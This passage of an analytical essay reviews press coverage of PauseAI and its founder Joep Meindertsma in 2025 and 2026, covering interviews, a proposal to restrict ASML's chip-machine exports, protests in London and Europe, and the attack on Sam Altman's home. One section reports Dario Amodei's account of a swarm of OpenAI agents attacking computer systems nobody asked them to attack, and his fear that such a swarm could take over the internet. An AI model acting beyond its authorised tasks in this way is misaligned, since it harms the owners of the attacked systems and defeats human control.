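Meindertsma still got long interviews, though often from smaller publications. The American newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter published *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* in July 2025. The online version is undated, but it refers to an interview "last week" and to the full text in the print issue of 21 July. The newsletter called PauseAI's website "the best in the world" at explaining the risks of AI to ordinary readers.

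This is the warmest praise in any of these articles, but the editor who wrote it did not check the website's contents carefully. The article describes a letter calling for a pause, launched in April 2023 and signed more than 33,000 times, followed immediately by a list that "includes people like" Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018. The pause letter dates from March, and the editor seems to have mixed up its signatories with a set of quotations about AI risk.

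The article opens by reporting that AI researchers put the chance that superintelligence leads to very bad outcomes at 14 percent on average. Meindertsma asked whether anyone would board a plane if its engineers gave it those odds. The newsletter did not name the survey behind the figure. A few very high answers can pull up an average. Aircraft engineers can also draw on a record of flights and crashes, but researchers forecasting superintelligence have no such record.

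In the newsletter, Meindertsma made his full argument, largely the one he and Barten had made in TIME, with new examples. He said a superintelligence with the goal of calculating pi might take over the world's computers and turn as much matter as possible into more of them. He compared the likely victims to ants under a new road and declined to bet on any particular way people would die. He said PauseAI's main goal was to stop AI before it could contribute meaningfully to AI research.

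The interviewer put one good objection to Meindertsma. Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, had said that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to kill everyone share a quasi-religious belief that AGI is coming. She also thought it unlikely to come soon. Meindertsma called the argument "very naive" and suggested it might be a way of coping. He said that brains are made of neurons, computers can simulate neurons, and chips are faster than brains. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks machines can never match people, but Hao's point was about timing, and on that he offered only the general trend of improving models. The interviewer could have pressed him for a date, given his 2023 forecasts.

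In the Netherlands and Flanders, PauseAI lists three more interviews:

- NRC, with three PauseAI members in 2024;
- Leidsch Dagblad, a regional newspaper from Leiden, with Meindertsma, undated;
- Doorbraak, a Flemish opinion site, with Meindertsma in 2025.

The list confirms only that the interviews exist, so they cannot count as evidence of friendly or hostile treatment. The NRC entry does show that the Dutch newspaper had interviewed several members together by 2024.

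### ASML and the Amsterdam protest

In the July 2025 interview, Meindertsma named the Dutch company ASML as one reason for hope. The most advanced AI chips come from a short chain of suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips using ASML's machines. Asked whether he would shut both companies down, he said no. He wanted governments to monitor who bought the chips, much as they supervise countries that acquire equipment for enriching uranium.

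On 13 December 2025 PauseAI gathered about 25 people in Amsterdam, by its own count, to urge the Dutch government and ASML to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence. ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. PauseAI argued that nobody could build a superintelligence quickly without these machines.

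PauseAI wanted the government to let ASML supply only customers who committed to a moratorium on superintelligence, accepted inspection by an independent commission, and required the same of their own business customers. The last condition was needed because ASML sells to chipmakers, not to AI laboratories. Under it, TSMC would have to impose the conditions on the companies that buy its chips. PauseAI said that AI for medicine and climate research could continue.

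Dutch journalists could ask their own government about the demand. Six months earlier, in June 2025, PauseAI had protested at Google DeepMind in London, which builds AI models. The Netherlands has no developer of that size, so a Dutch ban on training large models would have changed little, but a Dutch restriction on lithography machines could slow developers everywhere. It would also partly address Meindertsma's objection that a country pausing alone would fall behind, since its rivals would be short of chips as well.

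PauseAI's account of the day mentions no reporters, so it is unclear whether a Dutch newspaper or broadcaster covered it. An obvious point for a reporter to test was PauseAI's argument that a precedent existed because ASML already refused to export to China and Russia for national security reasons. But the United States had pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales to China, whereas the new conditions would fall hardest on American AI companies, and the Dutch government would have to impose them against the wishes of its most powerful ally.

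## 2026: larger protests, an attack in San Francisco and pause calls from AI companies

About 25 people gathered in Amsterdam, and eleven weeks later PauseAI's British branch helped organise a march in London that was more than ten times as large.

### The London march

PauseAI (2026) said in a 28 February press release that more than 300 people had marched that day from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. It called the march the largest protest ever specifically about AI. The marchers demanded that the chief executives of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. On the event page, PauseAI had explained that it meant a pause in principle, in which a company would stop if every competitor stopped at the same time and independent auditors monitored them all. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told a reporter that he would support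 one. PauseAI counted this as a win ("one down, two to go"), though the protests may not have influenced his view.

Independent reports mostly bear out the headcount. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak and cited a figure of 500 for the whole day from Pull the Plug, a new British group that organised the march with PauseAI. *Pull the Plug*, an article from the small independent outlet Real Media, put the crowd at a couple of hundred. The exception is an ally's account, Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), in which a media volunteer wrote that she had marched with "thousands" of others. PauseAI's claim to a record is harder to check, and Transformer wrote only that this was the biggest AI protest in the UK.

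The press release and the reports differ much more on what the march was about. PauseAI quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that most experts put the chance of human extinction from superintelligence between 10 and 50 percent. Transformer mentioned neither Russell nor the demand on chief executives, and wrote mainly about the variety of the crowd. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators accused AI companies of scraping their work. Many people brought up data centres and their water use. One speaker, who had won a lawsuit against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly talked about AI. Real Media described the marchers as opposing the "unregulated use" of AI by governments and corporations.

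At least one marcher was uneasy about this. That marcher's post, *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, described the event as mostly about "Billionaire Tech CEOs Bad", despite its stated purpose, and expressed hope that journalists would cover it as a protest about extinction. The first coverage was a "surprisingly positive" report in SWLondoner, a local news site, and a "mixed" one in MIT Technology Review. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch also listed coverage in The Independent and The Wall Street Journal, and called the march a great success of coalition building.

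Both judgements are reasonable. In 2023 Dutch digital rights groups had refused to sign a petition that mentioned existential risk, but in London a group concerned with present harms helped run the march. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, told Transformer that the two kinds of worry "don't have to be played out against each other". But the wider the coalition, the less reporters will write about extinction, as happened in San Francisco in 2024, when the headlines focused on the military contract instead.

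### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On Friday 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. Five days later Fortune published an article whose headline named PauseAI and Stop AI, followed by "Meet the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack on Sam Altman". Both groups had condemned the attack and denied that Moreno-Gama had ever been a member.

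PauseAI said that he had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which "contained explicit calls to violence". One message, dated 3 December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Thirty-four messages in two years is little more than one a month, which supports the denial, but he may have read far more than he wrote. PauseAI's statement also rules out only explicit calls to violence, and the December message could be a call to join a protest or to do something worse.

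Holly Elmore of PauseAI US answered most of the questions. She had been on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she felt "really smeared". She pointed out that anyone could join the server, that PauseAI US organised its own volunteers elsewhere, and that the suspect had never held an official role. Fortune explained that PauseAI US is a separate organisation, but later called her "Pause AI's Elmore". The article mentions Meindertsma once, as the man who founded the movement in Utrecht.

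Stop AI had given reporters more reason to ask about violence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group, which wants to ban AGI, in 2024 after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI over tactics. Police have since arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic. In November 2025 callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI had raised the alarm after Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of its leaders in a dispute and disappeared. No attack followed. That December, Politico ran an article about the group headlined "The 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate". Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

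Moreno-Gama had also joined Stop AI's online forum. According to the group, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told that it would, and stopped posting.

The main critic Fortune cited was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence but argued that "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose, can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric" even when nobody tells them to attack anyone. As an example, she cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore stresses to activists how little time may be left before human extinction.

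Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping together people who want to destroy technology by force and people who want regulation or a pause. He also thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment, and cited the Luddites, who he said turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

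Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, but this case can't establish it, because the young suspect may have sought out the server because he was already frightened. Her charge also applies well beyond PauseAI, since Altman had signed the extinction statement. Even if she is right, the warnings could still be true, because an accurate warning can also push someone to violence. The case doesn't support Sizemore's argument any better, since the suspect had found two groups that offered him peaceful things to do.

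In 2023, critics had called warnings of extinction exaggerated or convenient for AI companies. Weiss-Blatt treated the warnings themselves as dangerous. PauseAI had to defend its conduct before it could discuss its proposal, and Fortune did not quote anyone on whether a pause would work.

### From a pause button to a slowdown

On 5 June, Nieuws.nl carried a wire story about Anthropic's "pause button", based on a blog post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the researcher Marina Favaro. They described a future in which AI systems develop themselves faster than people can judge whether the results are good or bad. They wrote that the option to slow or pause would let society and safety research keep up.

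Meindertsma had voiced much the same worry to Corporate Crime Reporter a year earlier. The wire story ends with the commotion over Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find weaknesses in software security very quickly. That ability had scared Meindertsma most in June 2023. His interviews could have supported a strong case that he was prescient, but the story mentions neither him nor PauseAI. Wire stories seldom have room for background, and this one is only a few paragraphs long.

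Anthropic's chief executive went further on Saturday 12 September. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

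He asked for a slowdown and said plainly that it was not a pause: "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

- each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
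- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, but the other two depend on competitors and governments. Amodei's plan would let large training runs continue, so it falls short of PauseAI's treaty and even of the London marchers' milder demand of him. Clark and Favaro had come closer to these demands in June, since they at least wanted a pause to be possible.

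Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause earlier. He wrote, linking to the pause letter, that the idea had been around since 2023 but "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Carl Shulman made a similar argument for saving a pause until later. This is a serious objection to a pause for research, but it works less well against PauseAI, which wanted the time mainly to negotiate a treaty, and negotiators don't need a powerful model to study. Amodei himself also gave public deliberation as a reason to slow down.

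Journalists described Amodei's request differently. Gibson (2026) correctly used "slowdown" in the headline of *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, an article on a South African technology site. But she wrote that companies should slow their "rollout" of tools, while Amodei was concerned with how fast they improve their models. Dutch public radio described his request as a call for a pause.

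Karpf (2026) made the most pointed criticism of Amodei's position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. PauseAI would give the same answer as Karpf, and its proposed treaty would take the decision away from the companies. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

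### Reactions in the Netherlands and Flanders

A Dutch-language petition for a pause was already circulating when Amodei published his essay. WeMove Europe's *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026) ("AI for people, not for tech billionaires!"), from August, asked the European Union to take the lead on a temporary pause until developers could prove to independent inspectors that their systems were safe. It also asked for better protection of personal data and legal liability when AI does harm. To support its case, it cited the programmers who build AI. Three years after Meindertsma's toned-down petition, a general campaigning organisation was calling for both a pause and privacy protections in the same text.

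On 16 September, the public radio station NPO Radio 1 covered Amodei's call in *Techexperts cynisch over AI-pauze Anthropic* ("Tech experts cynical about Anthropic's AI pause"). It reported that he wanted a pause in AI development, which he had expressly ruled out. The headline is also inaccurate because only one of the two experts was cynical. Rob van den Hoven van Genderen, a professor of AI and robot law, compared the American companies to the nuclear powers, which kept their own weapons and forbade everyone else to develop any. He expected China to stay out of any treaty and the United States to refuse to pause without China.

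Lode Lauwaert, a professor of the philosophy of technology, thought a pause on very advanced AI was a good idea. He was hopeful about a worldwide treaty because countries had rejected human cloning before any scandal forced them to. The two professors were debating the central demand of PauseAI, which was founded in Utrecht, but the article does not mention the movement or Meindertsma.

Joop, the opinion site of the Dutch broadcaster BNNVARA, published *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen* ("If AI has a one in five chance of destroying us"), a commentary by Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect. Miailhe wrote that none of this was new, and credited Geoffrey Hinton as one of the first to put a number on the danger, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years. He argued for gradual steps, citing the diplomacy that led to the Montreal Protocol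 on the ozone layer. Governments first agreed only on definitions and a forum for comparing data, and adopted binding limits two years later. Meindertsma had used the same precedent in WIRED in 2024.

In a response on the Bits of Freedom website on 18 September, policy adviser Nadia Benaissa wrote that the "AI hysteria" was complete now that the developers themselves were warning of the end of humanity. She thought "all" was the word that worried people in "AI will kill us all", because armies were already using AI to kill people in Gaza and Iran. She added that the American technology lobby had helped to delay the EU's AI Act, which would now apply in full only in August 2028. She wrote that her own organisation had been warning about the risks of AI for years, but did not mention PauseAI.

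In Flanders, Walraven published his analysis in Apache on 2 November. His account of the autumn starts with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It then covers Amodei's essay and ends with an agreement of little more than 300 words that technology executives and President Trump reached at the White House. Walraven directed the distraction argument at these insiders. That argument fits them better than it fitted Meindertsma in 2023, because they have products to sell.

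Meindertsma is hard to find in the Dutch news of that period. A news search for his name finds no article from September to December 2026, although a newspaper could have quoted him behind a paywall. PauseAI's new arrangements for press requests could explain why reporters quoted other members instead, but not why the Dutch articles on Amodei's essay left out the whole movement. By then, a reporter writing about a pause could quote the head of a leading AI company and had less need to call a campaigner.

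### ASML in the opinion pages

PauseAI's idea of using ASML's machines to slow AI fared better. In mid-2026 Otto Barten and Kritika Maheshwari argued in the national daily De Volkskrant that ASML should sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab. Barten sits on PauseAI's board, and the group had made a similar demand in Amsterdam in December, so the article counts as campaigning.

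The reply is better evidence of how others saw the idea. In *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, an editorial in the Dutch chip industry's trade magazine Bits&Chips, Van Gerven (2026) called the two writers' concerns justified and agreed that AI was advancing faster than governments could oversee it. He rejected export limits because he thought only international agreements could restrain AI. His position was therefore closer to PauseAI's main proposal, a treaty, than his headline suggests.

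Another opinion piece urged the European Union to ban exports of ASML's machines. According to AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders*, a short summary on a news aggregator, the piece argued that a ban "could force the pause we all need". AInauten thought a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States. The summary names neither the writer nor PauseAI, so it is not evidence that the idea came from the Amsterdam protest.

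### Berlin, Prague and Stockholm

Reporters elsewhere in Europe did write about PauseAI, usually by covering its national branches. After Amodei's essay, the group held a rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany. On 16 September the Walsroder Zeitung published *PauseAI*, whose full headline includes the question of why worry about AI drives so few people onto the streets. The article is largely a profile of Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old who gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. Reporters had introduced Meindertsma in much the same way in 2023.

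As a student, Schmidt had thought superintelligence was at least fifty years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they could not control, and that someone else would deal with it if they did. The German newspaper's photo caption describes the rally as a demonstration for a slowdown in AI development, although PauseAI calls for a pause. That same week, Dutch radio reported Amodei's call for a slowdown as a call for a pause.

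The Czech report was the harshest of the year. Sedlák covered a demonstration in Prague on 31 August for the technology site Lupa.cz, in *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon* ("We must restrict new algorithms and chip production and regulate computing power"). He took the headline from the group's most far-reaching demands. The student organisers had hoped for at least 500 people, but he estimated that a few dozen came at most. He also reported that supporters from Brno were stuck on a train for 110 minutes. He wrote that the demonstration was about as likely to achieve its aims as he was to become head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

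This coverage strongly portrays PauseAI as fringe, but Sedlák attended the event and gave reasons for his view. He wrote that the speeches were so badly prepared that some listeners left in annoyance, and that Czechs worried about the cost of housing have more pressing problems than AI. He also reported that an earlier event had drawn eight people and conceded that public interest might grow.

Pause AI Sverige gathered several hundred people in Stockholm on 5 December, according to the Swedish news service Omni. That would put the demonstration in the same range as the London march, but the figure is third-hand. Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) ("Several hundred demonstrated in Stockholm for a pause in AI development"), which an AI wrote and a human editor reviews, took it from Omni, which took it from other Swedish media. The organisers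 had announced the march under the slogan "Control AI – before it's too late!" One of them, a 19-year-old, had told the magazine Arbetsvärlden that AI would change working life beyond anything people can imagine.
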